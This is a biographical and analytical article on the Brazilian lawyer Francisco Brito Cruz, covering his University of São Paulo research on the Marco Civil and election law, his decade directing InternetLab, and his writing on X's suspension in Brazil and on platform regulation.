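# Francisco Brito Cruz: law training at the University of São Paulo, InternetLab and later work

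## Legal training and research at the University of São Paulo

Francisco Brito Cruz, who also signs as Chico Brito Cruz, is a Brazilian lawyer and researcher who studies how law governs the internet, especially social media platforms and political campaigns. He earned his law degree at the University of São Paulo in 2011, a master's there in 2015 and a doctorate in 2019. During this period he co-founded InternetLab, a São Paulo think tank on human rights and digital technology, which he directed from 2014 to 2024 by his own account. He sat on the electoral law commission of the São Paulo bar in 2019 and 2020, and published his book *Novo jogo, velhas regras* ("New game, old rules") in 2020. He now teaches digital law at the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) in São Paulo. In 2025 he joined the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, investors and academics.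 Its profile *Francisco Brito Cruz* lists several of these posts but, like other member profiles, is more useful for dates than as evidence of influence.

### Brazilian internet law and election law

His university research deals with two bodies of Brazilian law, one for internet companies and one for elections. The first rests on the Marco Civil da Internet, Law 12.965 of 2014, a framework statute that sets users' rights and companies' duties. In the policy brief *Dever de cuidado e regulação de plataformas digitais*, Brito Cruz, Kira and Hartmann (2025) explain that under Article 19 of the law, as enacted, a platform is liable for harm caused by a user's post only if it disobeys a court order to remove the post. If someone complains to a social network about a defamatory post, the network may delete it under its own terms, but refusing to do so does not make it liable. Companies that only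 supply the internet connection are not liable for users' posts.

Article 19's rule has two exceptions. Separate legislation and case law govern copyright. For nudity or private sexual acts published without consent, Article 21 makes the platform liable if it ignores a notice, even without a court order.

The Supreme Federal Court (STF), Brazil's highest court, decides whether such a rule is constitutional. When the STF grants a case "general repercussion", its ruling guides how the law is applied in other cases. The court began hearing two such cases on platform liability in November 2024 and later narrowed Article 19.

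The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) has a broader role than most courts. It runs elections, judges disputes about them, issues binding rules on campaigning, and can act without a lawsuit. In Resolution 23.732 of 2024, for example, it required platforms to set up libraries of political advertisements and to adapt their content moderation, the way they write and enforce rules on what users may post.

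### Degrees, fellowships and the NDIS

As an undergraduate, Brito Cruz held a scholarship in the sociology of law group of the Programa de Educação Tutorial, a tutorial programme. BrCris' *Francisco Carvalho de Brito Cruz*, an entry in a Brazilian research database, names Jean Paul Cabral Veiga da Rocha as his tutor. His master's dissertation, *Direito, democracia e cultura digital* (Brito Cruz, 2015), instead names José Eduardo Faria as tutor from 2008 on, and thanks Veiga da Rocha for guidance going back to the same group. Veiga da Rocha supervised his undergraduate final paper, master's and doctorate. The dissertation's theory came from Faria's account of how lawmaking is changing. Brito Cruz's first direct contact with internet regulation came outside the university, at the law firm Rodrigues Barbosa, Mac Dowell de Figueiredo e Gasparian.

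He then created the Law, Internet and Society Nucleus (NDIS), a research group at the law school, with Dennys Antonialli, a friend from his coursework. Brito Cruz wrote that one could count the serious Brazilian studies of the subject at the time on one's fingers, and that for a decade only one legal research centre, at FGV in Rio de Janeiro, had worked on it. He coordinated the NDIS from 2012 to 2014 and again from 2016 to 2019, according to the Global Network Initiative; an older conference profile, RightsCon's *Francisco Brito Cruz*, lists only the first period. The group took part in debates on pending legislation. In 2013, while Congress was considering the Marco Civil, the NDIS published a paper by Pedro Henrique Ramos on net neutrality, the rule that carriers must treat all internet traffic alike.

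In 2012 Antonialli and Brito Cruz won the first Marco Civil da Internet e Desenvolvimento prize with a monograph, *O direito de saber quem é* ("The right to know who it is"), an empirical study of the disclosure of internet users' data. Brito Cruz later drew on it to observe that Brazilians tend to link anonymity with impunity, and that foreign internet companies often argued in Brazilian courts that another country's jurisdiction applied, because the parent company ran the service or the data was stored abroad. BrCris lists Google and FGV's São Paulo school as the prize's sponsors. Google had a direct stake in the bill the prize was named after.

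In 2013 he was a visitor at Berkeley's Center for the Study of Law and Society through an exchange run by a Brazilian network for empirical legal research. In 2018 he attended the Oxford Internet Institute's summer doctoral programme with the project that became his thesis.

### The master's dissertation on the drafting of the Marco Civil

In his dissertation, Brito Cruz reconstructs how the Brazilian government drafted the Marco Civil with the help of an online public consultation. His account begins in the 2000s, when Congress approached the internet mainly through criminal law. Senator Eduardo Azeredo pushed hard for the leading proposal, Bill 84/1999. Opponents said that its broad offences would make criminals of ordinary users and turn access providers into informers. They called it the "digital AI-5", after a notorious 1968 decree of the military dictatorship. An online petition against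 it had 5,000 signatures on 8 July 2008 and 160,000 by December. Ronaldo Lemos, who ran the FGV centre in Rio, had proposed in 2007 that Brazil settle users' civil rights before it created new crimes. In June 2009 President Lula attacked the Azeredo bill at a free software forum in Porto Alegre and asked the Ministry of Justice to draft an alternative.

Brito Cruz asked how officials conceived and ran the consultation, what legal solutions it produced, and how Congress received them. He hypothesized that the consultation offered a way around a congressional debate that criminal-law bills had blocked.

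He used three kinds of evidence: the consultation platform and the comments on it; press, social media and earlier scholarship; and interviews with the people who designed and managed the process. He held a few long interviews rather than many short ones and asked everyone the same questions. He did not interview participants, activists or companies, so most of the inside testimony came from the organisers. He took the other groups' views from public statements and other people's research, and showed passages to representatives of interested sectors so that they could point out errors. He built the database of comments with Daniel Arbix, whom he also interviewed. Arbix had been chief of staff in the ministry's legislative office when the project began, though the counts rest on published reports that anyone can check.

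Guilherme Almeida de Almeida, who succeeded Arbix, recalled in an interview that the ministry's own IT department estimated that launching a platform would take two and a half years. He instead opened a blog on a WordPress site that the Ministry of Culture already ran, and the consultation went live on 29 October 2009.

The process had two phases. In the first, users discussed principles, and officials posted short texts on individual and collective rights, intermediary liability, and guidelines for government. In the second, in April and May 2010, officials posted a draft bill and opened a separate discussion under each provision. The ministry also accepted contributions through email, Twitter and blogs. Almeida rejected the popular description of the process as collaborative drafting because the ministry kept the final decision on the wording throughout.

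| Participants | Phase one | Phase two | Distinct participants overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 118 | 152 | 254 |
| Organisations | 15 | 35 | 43 |
| Brazilian diplomatic missions | none | 34 | 34 |
| Total | 133 | 221 | 331 |

Brito Cruz gives 245 as the total for phase two, but the parts he lists add up to 221. Only 221 fits his overall total once one subtracts the 23 participants who took part in both phases. The diplomatic missions reported on internet regulation in the countries where they were posted, at the Foreign Ministry's request, and did not offer opinions.

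The 331 participants were a small number for a law that would govern internet use across the country, and a few of them did most of the writing. Those with more than five contributions produced about 75 percent of the material in phase one and about 80 percent in phase two. Two users wrote 254 comments in the first phase and 287 in the second. Only about a quarter of Brazilian households had internet access at the time. Companies and trade associations tended to comment in the last days or by email, which left others little chance to reply. Brito Cruz thought this might be strategy or might reflect slow internal decisions.

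However, the ministry did not take up the views of the two most active users, who were hostile to almost any regulation. The text changed instead because of a dense legal argument between two scholars, Marcel Leonardi and Marcelo Thompson, over what became Article 19.

The ministry's first draft followed a "notice and takedown" model, which made a platform liable for a post if it received a complaint and left the post up. Leonardi objected that companies would then delete anything that drew a complaint, lawful or not, and that the model put a private firm in the position of a judge. Thompson answered that waiting for court orders would be slow and would flood the courts. He preferred a system in which the platform forwards the complaint to the author, who can stand by the post and take full responsibility for it. He argued that many unlawful posts would disappear because their authors would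 not bother to defend them. After 25 days of debate, the ministry replaced its wording with the opposite rule, which made platforms liable only after a court order. Almeida described the switch partly as an experiment to draw out new arguments, but the new rule stayed.

Thompson later pointed out that Leonardi became Google Brazil's public policy director in April 2011, a year after the proposal. He said he knew of no professional tie between Leonardi and the company at the time of the proposal. Brito Cruz accepted that the rule clearly benefited large platforms by sparing them the cost of judging complaints, and noted that it also had wide support among free speech activists.

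Congress then reopened several questions that the consultation had settled. The consultation text let online services choose whether to keep records of their users' activity, although the Federal Police had asked for compulsory retention. In Congress, six parties said they would vote for the bill only if it made retention compulsory, and the final law requires commercial services to keep such records for six months. Pressure from the broadcaster Globo and the Ministry of Culture led to the copyright exception to Article 19. The article's other exception resulted from public shock at the suicides of two girls after intimate images of them had circulated online. The bill went onto the Chamber's agenda at least six times without a vote. It moved only after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of American surveillance, including of President Dilma Rousseff's telephone, led her to demand urgent treatment.

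Brito Cruz concluded that, as he had hypothesized, the consultation had gathered officials, academics, activists and companies behind a positive agenda of users' rights, and that this coalition had displaced the criminal-law agenda. He also read the case as support for Faria's view that legislatures open up and loosen their procedures when a subject is technical and risky, because politicians do not want sole responsibility for it. Like his interviewees, he saw online participation as an addition to the ordinary legislative process, not a replacement for elected representatives.

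Brito Cruz's account is weakest on causation, because it is hard to say how much the consultation added to a campaign that was already winning. Talks on the Azeredo bill were cooling by early July 2009, nearly four months before the consultation opened, and the government's allies in Congress helped keep it stalled. He argued that the two could not be separated, since the consultation grew out of the campaign and gave it a text to defend. That is persuasive as history, but it makes the case a poor guide to what a consultation could achieve without a movement behind it. He acknowledged that the features of one rare and recent event might not recur elsewhere, and that without figures from comparable consultations nobody could say whether hundreds of participants and thousands of comments were many or few.

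### The doctoral thesis and *Novo jogo, velhas regras*

For his doctorate, Brito Cruz moved from the making of internet law to the law of elections. *Definindo as regras do jogo: a regulação de campanhas políticas e a internet* ("Defining the rules of the game: the regulation of political campaigns and the internet"; Brito Cruz, 2019) examines how the internet changes political campaigning, and how those changes interact with the values, legal structures and intended effects of Brazilian campaign regulation. Veiga da Rocha again supervised him. According to the university's repository, he defended the 380-page thesis before a committee that included Leonardi, the scholar behind the wording of Article 19.

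The thesis came straight after the bitter 2018 presidential election, which Jair Bolsonaro won. The defeated Workers' Party boycotted his inauguration, alleging "criminal manipulation" of social networks. Critics complained that campaign rules had been inadequate. Rosa Weber, then president of the TSE, told reporters that the court had "not yet discovered the miracle" against fake news. Brito Cruz accepted the common reply that campaigns have always involved lies and rumours, but he saw something new in the widespread belief that manipulation on social networks could taint an entire election.

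Brito Cruz's argument begins with Brazilian law on campaign speech, which is built around the concept of "electoral propaganda" and is meant mainly to keep competition between candidates fair. The concept had long been applied to broadcasting, and legislators and judges later extended it to the internet, including paid online advertising. Brito Cruz found that this left the rules limited and undeveloped for newer techniques such as automated accounts, the use of personal data and campaigning through private messaging networks.

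WhatsApp is his example of the last of these. A television spot is public, so a rival can record it and complain, and a judge can watch it and order it off the air. A message that supporters forward between private groups has no channel or time slot, and often no visible author. A court may well have the power to forbid such a message but no practical way to find it.

Brito Cruz's thesis draws on scholarship, court decisions, legal commentary, journalism and research at InternetLab, rather than on a large dataset of his own. He set himself rules for handling these sources. He would not claim that a campaign technique had changed votes. He would use press reports where scholarship was missing, giving more weight to those based on documents or on interviews with people involved. He would also distrust the sales claims of political marketing firms, which gain when people believe their tools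 work. These are sensible precautions, and the first means that the thesis can show where the law has gaps but not whether those gaps decided the 2018 election.

Letramento published *Novo jogo, velhas regras* in 2020. Its subtitle gives the subject as democracy and law in an age of new political propaganda and fake news. In their 2025 brief, Brito Cruz and colleagues cite the book for the point that online campaigning is hard to regulate with "pre-digital" frameworks such as election law. Their example is Pablo Marçal, an influencer and motivational coach who ran for mayor of São Paulo in 2024, relying on a huge social media following, and nearly reached the second round. Judges repeatedly ordered platforms to take down his profiles. According to the brief, the third profile he created gained almost a million followers in two hours.

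The Marçal case is strong evidence that an order against a single account does little when the audience can follow the candidate to the next one, but weaker evidence that old election law cannot adapt. Brito Cruz and colleagues also report that deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI, were less common in the 2024 campaign than many had expected, possibly because the TSE had banned them in advance.

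## Founding and directing InternetLab, 2014 to 2024

InternetLab opened as a non-profit research centre in 2014, the year the Marco Civil became law. Its staff write reports and try to get courts, legislators and companies to act on them. According to Devex's early profile, *InternetLab*, it had 6 to 25 staff and followed an "entrepreneurial nonprofit model", which meant doing scholarly research in the spirit of an academic think tank.

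InternetLab's leaders came from the NDIS at the São Paulo law school. Mariana Valente followed Brito Cruz as the group's coordinator, from 2014 to 2016, according to her CV at the University of St. Gallen. Dennys Antonialli, his co-founder there, also coordinated it for a time, according to *Dennys Marcelo Antonialli*, a profile by the research funder FAPESP. In 2021 InternetLab ran a clinic on free expression inside the NDIS, and the law school still hosted its yearly congress on criminal procedure in the digital age. InternetLab's advisory board that year included José Eduardo Faria, whose theory of lawmaking Brito Cruz had used in his dissertation, and Marcel Leonardi, who had argued for the court-order rule in Article 19. Because InternetLab is legally a private association with the university as a partner, it is safer to say that the two share a circle of people than to call it a university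 spin-off.

The Global Network Initiative calls Brito Cruz a co-founder of InternetLab but does not name the others. Antonialli and Valente are the likely candidates, since Valente dates her work there from 2014 and both were directors by 2016.

### The directors and their titles

Antonialli was the centre's first known executive director. *Data Protection in Brazil* (Abreu, Nakagawa and Ruiz, 2016) lists him under that title, with Brito Cruz and Valente as directors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, quoted him as executive director in April 2018 (EFF, 2018), and he still held the post in June 2019, according to his RightsCon conference profile (*Dennys Antonialli*, 2019). Brito Cruz's author note in *Uma nova ordem global nas políticas digitais?* (Cruz and Carvalho, 2025) states that he "founded and directed" InternetLab between 2014 and 2024. He was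 not its executive director for the whole decade, but the note is compatible with the other records if "directed" means that he was one of its directors.

Antonialli left the leadership between June 2019 and the end of 2021. Brito Cruz and Valente then ran the centre together as general directors, which probably explains why some profiles call him "co-director". One of these, the World Movement for Democracy's *Francisco Brito Cruz (Brazil)*, mentions his doctorate, so it must date from 2019 or later.

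He became executive director in a restructuring that InternetLab (2023) described in its annual report for 2021. In this post he coordinated the centre as a whole, represented it and could nominate the other directors. Valente, who had started teaching at St. Gallen in Switzerland that year, became associate director, in charge of research supervision and international work. Two research coordinators, Fernanda Martins and Heloisa Massaro, joined them as directors in 2022. InternetLab gave no day or month for Brito Cruz's appointment, but in its next annual report it called 2022 the first year of the new board (InternetLab, 2024), so he may have taken up the title late in 2021 or at the start of 2022.

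The restructuring also fixed a weakness in the centre's governance. Before 2021, Brito Cruz and Valente were the only members of the general assembly, which elects the executive director, so the directors answered to themselves. Three outsiders then joined, bringing the assembly to five: João Brant, a communications policy researcher; Silvana Bahia, who ran projects at the technology non-profit Olabi; and Laura Schertel, a law professor who specialises in data protection. The assembly now elects the executive director for three-year terms. Brant left in 2023 to become the federal government's secretary for digital policy (InternetLab, 2025).

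Antonialli had a doctorate in constitutional law from the University of São Paulo and a master's from Stanford, and had worked on technology and civil liberties at the American Civil Liberties Union in Northern California. According to RightsCon, he testified before both Congress and the STF. Valente had come from FGV's technology and society centre in Rio, and worked on copyright, gender and hate speech. She published a book on misogyny on the internet in 2023.

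Martins coordinated the centre's work on inequality before she became a director. In 2021 her team and FGV's São Paulo law school studied court rulings on racism in seven Brazilian states. The researchers found 1,450 rulings on offline cases and 77 on online ones. They took this as a sign that few victims of online racism reach the courts.

### Funding

In 2021, foundations and other non-profits supplied about 85 percent of InternetLab's income, companies about 10 percent, and development agencies the rest. The Ford Foundation, Luminate, the Open Society Foundations and Google gave general support, and Facebook paid for project work. Research took about three quarters of spending that year. In 2023, Google still gave general support, Meta and TikTok paid for projects, and companies supplied 9.35 percent of income.

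Google, Meta and TikTok all had a great deal to gain or lose from the rules InternetLab was debating in Congress and the courts. InternetLab's funding policy forbids money that requires party-political activity, or that a reasonable person could see as favouring private interests against the public interest. Staff must vet large grants in advance with the fiscal council, which also approves the centre's accounts.

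Those rules guard against a funder who asks for something, but do less about one who pays for work it already agrees with. The published percentages also do not show how much each company gave. Still, providing a tenth of income gives limited influence, and the centre did name the companies. By 2025 InternetLab listed Google, Meta and TikTok as former funders, although WhatsApp, which Meta owns, was paying for a project.

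### How the centre turned research into policy

InternetLab usually studied a problem, published recommendations and took them to the people about to make a decision. It might answer a public consultation or file an *amicus curiae* brief, a submission from an outsider meant to help a court. For bills in Congress, it often worked through the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, an alliance of more than 40 Brazilian groups. In 2021 it counted eight technical submissions and 162 interviews, articles and press citations; in 2023 it counted three and 131. These figures measure activity and give little evidence of whether the work changed any decisions.

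InternetLab also dealt directly with platforms. It helped write the revised Santa Clara Principles, international standards for content moderation, and belonged to Twitter's Trust and Safety Council. In comments to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, the centre used Donald Trump's suspension to argue that Meta should respond to political conditions in every country where it operates, including Brazil.

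### Mapping data protection law

The World Movement for Democracy names Brito Cruz as lead of the InternetLab Reports project but does not describe its methods or findings. *Data Protection in Brazil*, a draft legal review, credits him as a collaborator. Abreu and colleagues prepared it in April and May 2016 for the Asociación por los Derechos Civiles, a rights group in Argentina.

Brazil had no general data protection law at the time, so the researchers pieced the rules together from the constitution, sector laws, regulations and pending bills. One of the main difficulties was a constitutional clause on the secrecy of communications, which leading scholars, and the STF in a 2006 ruling, read as protecting messages in transit but not in storage. A telephone call in progress therefore had a specific guarantee, while an email on a server was protected only by the broader right to privacy. The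 Marco Civil closed that gap by requiring a court order for access to stored private communications.

The law that set the six-month rule for online services also made internet providers store connection records for a year. A 2016 decree then limited what officials could request without a court order. They had to give a legal basis and identify the people whose account details they wanted, and they could not make generic requests for whole groups. Companies that did not collect such details did not have to start.

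The review described the law as written. Abreu and colleagues had asked telecommunications companies about their actual practices but were still waiting for replies, and filled some of the gaps with InternetLab's other research.

### Rating internet providers

InternetLab's other research included *Quem Defende Seus Dados?* ("Who defends your data?"), a rating of how internet providers treat customers' data when the authorities ask for it. InternetLab adapted it from an American project by EFF and published seven editions between 2016 and 2022, according to EFF's *¿Quién defiende tus datos?*. The rating gave companies stars that customers could compare, with the aim of making the companies compete on privacy.

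Researchers scored each company in six categories:

- how clearly it explained its handling of personal data;
- what it required before it gave data to the authorities;
- whether it fought abusive requests or laws in court;
- whether it defended privacy in public debates;
- whether it published transparency reports, with counts of government requests;
- whether it told customers that the authorities had asked for their data.

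EFF reported that, for the first edition, companies could answer a questionnaire, give a private interview and send further evidence. The eight services in that edition accounted for more than 90 percent of Brazilian connections. InternetLab later lowered the threshold for inclusion from 10 percent of the market to 1 percent, which brought in smaller providers.

| Edition | Coverage | Highest-rated company | Companies with a star for notifying customers |
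|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 8 services | TIM, 2¾ stars | none |
| 2018 | 8 brands | Vivo, 4 stars | none |
| 2020 | 8 providers | TIM | none |
| 2021 | 6 providers | TIM, 4¾ stars | none |

Scores rose, but the editions are not strictly comparable because InternetLab changed the tests. In 2020 it checked whether companies had resisted government pressure for telephone data during the pandemic. In 2021, after breaches that had exposed more than 100 million mobile numbers, it looked at what the companies said publicly about security. That year researchers also asked the companies for the personal data held on them. Oi, TIM, Vivo and Brisanet sent only basic subscriber information, although the law entitled customers to all their data, and Algar did not answer.

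InternetLab criticised Claro, Oi and TIM for "generic answers" about the breaches. Vivo, which faced similar accusations, told the authorities that it had checked its systems and found no security incident. InternetLab complained that Vivo had not mentioned any improvement to its security either.

EFF (2021) concluded that the ratings had encouraged providers to compete to improve their standards. EFF was not a neutral judge, because it had helped create the project, and it also attributed some of the improvement to Brazil's data protection law, which took effect in 2020. The best evidence that the ratings themselves had an influence is that Algar rose from no star to a full star for its rules on handing data to the authorities. Algar had published its first such guidelines, in the detail that InternetLab had been asking for.

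Customer notification is the best evidence that the scores had limited influence. Brazilian law often allowed companies to warn customers about surveillance requests but did not require it, and years of low scores did not persuade any of them to do so. InternetLab was still reporting the same failure in 2022, when EFF described the year's progress as moderate. Public embarrassment seems to have worked when companies needed to improve a document, but much less well when they needed to tell a customer that the police were interested.

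Brito Cruz was a director throughout the project, but the rating should be credited more to InternetLab than to him. EFF quoted Antonialli on the results in 2018 and Bárbara Simão, who ran the centre's privacy research, in 2021.

### Election rules and messaging apps

InternetLab's election work was closer to the subject of Brito Cruz's doctoral thesis, which dealt with why courts struggle to police political messages on private messaging apps. In 2021 InternetLab started a study of how Brazilians talk about politics on these apps, using discussion groups and a sample survey. Massaro coordinated the centre's research on information and politics that year.

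InternetLab also joined a study group that tried to connect election law with data protection law. A campaign that buys a list of telephone numbers, for instance, raises questions under both. The group published recommendations and presented them at a seminar attended by officials from the TSE and the data protection authority.

When the TSE opened a consultation on its rules for the 2022 election, InternetLab sent proposals on voters' data, authentic public debate, equal opportunity between candidates and free expression. It reported in one passage that the TSE had adopted its suggestions "totally or partially", and in another made the weaker claim that the court had taken up a good part of them. It is unclear from either passage whether other groups had proposed the same changes. Even so, this is the clearest case in these years of an official body writing InternetLab's ideas into binding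 rules.

Brito Cruz also published on the subject under his own name. Besides *Novo jogo, velhas regras*, he co-wrote *Direito Eleitoral na Era Digital* ("Electoral law in the digital age", 2019), according to the Global Network Initiative.

### Filings at the Supreme Federal Court

In September 2021 the federal government issued Provisional Measure 1,068, an executive order with immediate legal force that restricted how platforms could moderate content. InternetLab's directors believed the government wanted to protect its own propaganda networks. The centre had just published a paper on the proposal, and presented the paper's findings to the STF as an *amicus curiae*.

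It argued that moderation is not the same as censorship. People targeted by abuse may stop posting if a platform leaves it up, so a rule against removing content can reduce the number of people who speak. A company can also silence someone by deleting a lawful post, and the directors answered this objection by saying that moderation had to be transparent, fair and accountable. That standard is reasonable but difficult to turn into law. The position also suited the platforms that funded part of the centre's work, because the measure would have limited what they could remove.

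A later case concerned spyware, software that gives an outsider secret access to someone's device or communications. The Federal Police had opened an inquiry into the intelligence agency Abin's use of a tool called First Mile. The prosecutor-general then asked the STF to address the lack of a law on such tools. InternetLab took part in the court's public hearing and filed a joint brief with Data Privacy Brasil, another research organisation.

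The two groups argued that a government that buys spyware finances a market in security weaknesses. Those weaknesses make everyone's communications less safe, including those of people who are not under investigation, and so damage public debate and trust in democratic institutions. This argument goes further than a demand for warrants, because the state would still be financing the market even if a judge approved every use. The court had not yet ruled when InternetLab described the case in its report on 2023.

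In other filings, the centre argued that the authorities had used the dictatorship-era National Security Law to silence ordinary social media users, and that police should not collect data on unidentified groups of people in the hope of finding a suspect. These were the centre's positions, and specialist coordinators ran the research behind them. As a director, Brito Cruz shared responsibility for the positions, but he was not necessarily their author.

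The annual letters he signed with the other directors reflect his own views more closely. In the letter on 2022, the four directors described Bill 2630 as a kind of next chapter after the Marco Civil and warned that a quick answer to a current problem could create new threats to other rights. He also spoke for the centre in the press. In March 2023, the news site Nexo published an interview with him about the bill, headlined "Regulating the platforms is the task of our generation".

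### The handover to Fernanda Campagnucci

Brito Cruz was a director until 2024, according to his author note. A three-year term that began in 2021 would have ended then, although InternetLab did not give that as the reason. His successor, Fernanda Campagnucci, trained as a journalist and holds a doctorate in public administration. She had worked on transparency and open data at São Paulo's city hall and led Open Knowledge Brazil from 2019 to 2024, according to mySociety (2025).

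She was executive director by 4 August 2025, when the government appointed her to the president's economic and social development council, according to Costa (2025) in *Executive Director of InternetLab Joins Brazilian President's Advisory Council* on the centre's website. The exact date of the handover is unclear. Some profiles still give Brito Cruz's old titles. Tech Policy Press' *Chico Brito Cruz* lists him as executive director, BrCris as current director and the World Movement for Democracy's site as co-director.

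## Articles, policy papers and posts on platforms and AI

In October 2024, while Brito Cruz was still running InternetLab, he and Iná Jost, its head of research, wrote about a court order that had blocked the social network X, formerly Twitter, in Brazil for about 40 days. *X vs. Brazil* (Jost and Brito Cruz, 2024) defended the suspension but criticised the judge who ordered it. In 2025 Brito Cruz co-wrote two longer texts on how much a country like Brazil can demand of foreign platforms and what it should demand.

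### The suspension of X

The judge was Alexandre de Moraes of the STF. Since 2019 he had led the court's inquiries into online attacks on its justices and into attempts to overthrow Brazilian democracy. The STF opened these inquiries itself and has kept most of the proceedings secret. Moraes also presided over the TSE from August 2022 to June 2024. Under him, the TSE monitored social media, reported some posts to platforms for removal under their own rules, and ordered the removal of others.

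On 7 August 2024 Moraes ordered X to remove seven accounts that people were using to intimidate a federal officer. X refused, and its fines rose to $26,000 a day. The court tried to seize the company's Brazilian assets. It later froze the accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company also controlled by X's owner, Elon Musk, because it considered the two firms to be in practice one economic group. Jost and Brito Cruz write that Moraes also fined X's legal representative in Brazil and ordered the representative's arrest. Musk then announced that X was closing its Brazilian operation.

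On 28 August the STF rejected X's appeal because a company could not appeal on behalf of its users. Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a new representative. X did not, so he ordered a nationwide block on 30 August, which a panel of the court confirmed within days. About 22 million people in Brazil lost access, according to Cruz and Carvalho. Moraes lifted the block on 8 October, after X removed the accounts, appointed a representative and paid R$28.6 million (about $5.24 million).

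Jost and Brito Cruz held X responsible for the block. They thought the missing representative mattered mainly because someone had to receive the court's orders. In their view, X's real offence was ignoring those orders, and if a company can choose which orders to obey, the court cannot rely on any of them being followed. They wrote that the court had no other way to enforce its decision. They acknowledged that outsiders cannot fully check this while parts of the case are under seal, but the fines and the attempt to seize assets had already failed.

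Jost and Brito Cruz also sharply criticised the court. Moraes had suspended profiles indefinitely, as a precaution and in secret proceedings, which they thought undermined the due process on which the court's defence of democracy relied. His original order also blocked VPN apps, which let people get around a national block, and he set fines for users. Jost and Brito Cruz wrote that the VPN ban "went way beyond the line". Moraes withdrew the ban but told the police to watch for people evading the suspension.

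Their most important criticism was of the ruling that platforms cannot appeal on their users' behalf, because that ruling could affect every platform in Brazil. If a judge suspends someone's account in a sealed case, that person may have no lawyer and may not know the reasons. If the platform cannot appeal either, perhaps nobody will challenge the order.

The block was also hard to carry out because the court depended on the companies that carry X's traffic. The telecommunications agency, Anatel, had to get a very large number of internet providers to cut off X, and some did not comply. X briefly came back in late September after it hired Cloudflare, which handles traffic for websites. Starlink, which Musk also controlled, refused to block X, then gave way the next day. Jost and Brito Cruz considered it controversial to freeze Starlink's money, but thought its refusal strengthened Moraes's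 claim that X and Starlink acted as one.

### "Radical First Amendmentism"

In April 2025 Brito Cruz and Danyelle Reis Carvalho, a researcher at InternetLab, described the dispute as part of a larger political shift among American technology companies. On 7 January Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had announced looser rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. He also promised to work with President Trump against governments that, he said, attacked American companies and pushed for more censorship.

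Cruz and Carvalho call the outlook behind this *primeiro-emendismo radical*, or "radical First Amendmentism", after the US constitutional amendment that protects free speech. People who hold it regard any contact between governments and platforms about content as improper pressure. They want platforms to moderate very little and to stay out of politically sensitive subjects, even if this lets more violent posts circulate. They also expect America's very broad protection of speech to prevail in countries with different laws.

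This goes beyond traditional American doctrine. Section 230, a 1996 US law, shields platforms from liability for users' posts and protects their freedom to remove posts they consider harmful. A social network that bans racist insults is exercising its own right to free speech under the usual reading of the First Amendment, but much of the same moderation looks like censorship under the radical version.

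For several years after 2016, the companies had moved in the opposite direction, under pressure over Trump's first election, the Brexit referendum and Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. They enlarged their safety teams, consulted outside groups and grudgingly accepted European regulation. Meta agreed to be bound by its Oversight Board in individual cases. Cruz and Carvalho also see weaknesses in these arrangements. They cite the legal scholar Brenda Dvoskin, who argues that such bodies work within limits set by the companies that pay for them. Meta, for instance, listened to feminists worried about privacy but often left out those who defend sex workers.

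After buying Twitter in 2022, Musk dissolved its Trust and Safety Council, on which InternetLab had held a seat. Brito Cruz and Carvalho were therefore writing partly about the loss of a system they knew from the inside, and they had a reason to regret the change.

Cruz and Carvalho's best evidence against Musk's claim to be a free speech absolutist is his company's compliance with the governments of Turkey and India. During Turkey's 2023 election, the company restricted posts critical of President Erdoğan and said it did so to keep the service available there. In India it removed a BBC documentary about Prime Minister Modi and suspended accounts belonging to activists, journalists and members of parliament. Yet it defied a Brazilian court over seven accounts. They attribute this selective compliance to commercial interests and geopolitics, or simply to Musk's mood.

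Market size may explain part of it. In 2024 Meta earned 47.8 percent of its revenue from users in North America and 24.1 percent from users in Europe. Latin America was part of a "rest of the world" category that accounted for 8.8 percent. The European Union can therefore impose costly rules and expect a large platform to stay, but Brazil has less bargaining power.

Meta's changes were more orderly than Musk's. The company resumed recommending political posts, which it had limited since 2021. It confined its automated filters to severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud, so other posts would stay up at least until someone reported them. It relaxed its rules on hateful conduct to allow, for example, claims that LGBT people are mentally ill. It also ended its partnership with professional fact-checkers, starting in the United States, and adopted notes written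 by users, as X had done.

Cruz and Carvalho thought the combination was dangerous because Meta would promote more political material while checking less of it. They predicted that Meta's transparency reports would show a sharp drop in removals. Such a drop would confirm that Meta was enforcing less, but it would not by itself show that harm had increased, since some of the posts Meta used to remove were lawful and harmless.

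They also expected platforms' resistance to local rules to become part of trade negotiations. This soon happened to Brazil, when Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods in July 2025. In his letter to President Lula, he gave the STF's orders to American social media companies as one of the reasons.

### Whether technology decides elections

Cruz and Carvalho were alarmed about the platforms, but they rejected the claim, made by many progressive commentators after Trump's first victory, that disinformation or targeted advertising had decided the result. The companies also denied it, while still selling advertising on the promise that it persuades people. Cruz and Carvalho pointed out this contradiction but thought the companies were right about causation. Explaining an election by one technology, or by "fake news" in general, leaves out economic anxiety, culture and the history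 of a country's institutions.

Brito Cruz had held this view for years. He titled a 2019 chapter *Fake News definem uma eleição?* ("Does fake news decide an election?"), and in his thesis he had refused to claim that any campaign technique had changed votes. His position is compatible with platforms having some effect, since a false message can harm the person it targets or mislead some voters without changing who wins.

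Cruz and Carvalho suggest that critics reached a dead end when they based their demands for regulation on the platforms' supposed power over election results. If rules depend on proof that Facebook swung an election, a company can defeat them by showing that the proof is weak. A rule that makes platforms disclose who paid for a political advertisement is much easier to justify, because voters have an interest in knowing that whatever the result.

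### A duty of care for platforms

The other 2025 text, *Duty of care and regulation of digital platforms* (Brito Cruz, Kira and Hartmann, 2025), discusses what might replace Article 19's focus on individual posts in Brazil. It is the English version of their policy brief and summarises a workshop held in São Paulo in November 2024 with 28 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. The British Academy funded the project, a collaboration between the University of Sussex and Insper, a Brazilian university.

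The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may report what others said but not who said it. Most of the brief therefore records what "participants" or "some participants" thought, with no names and few numbers. Those opinions are not necessarily Brito Cruz's own, and most people in the room may not have shared them.

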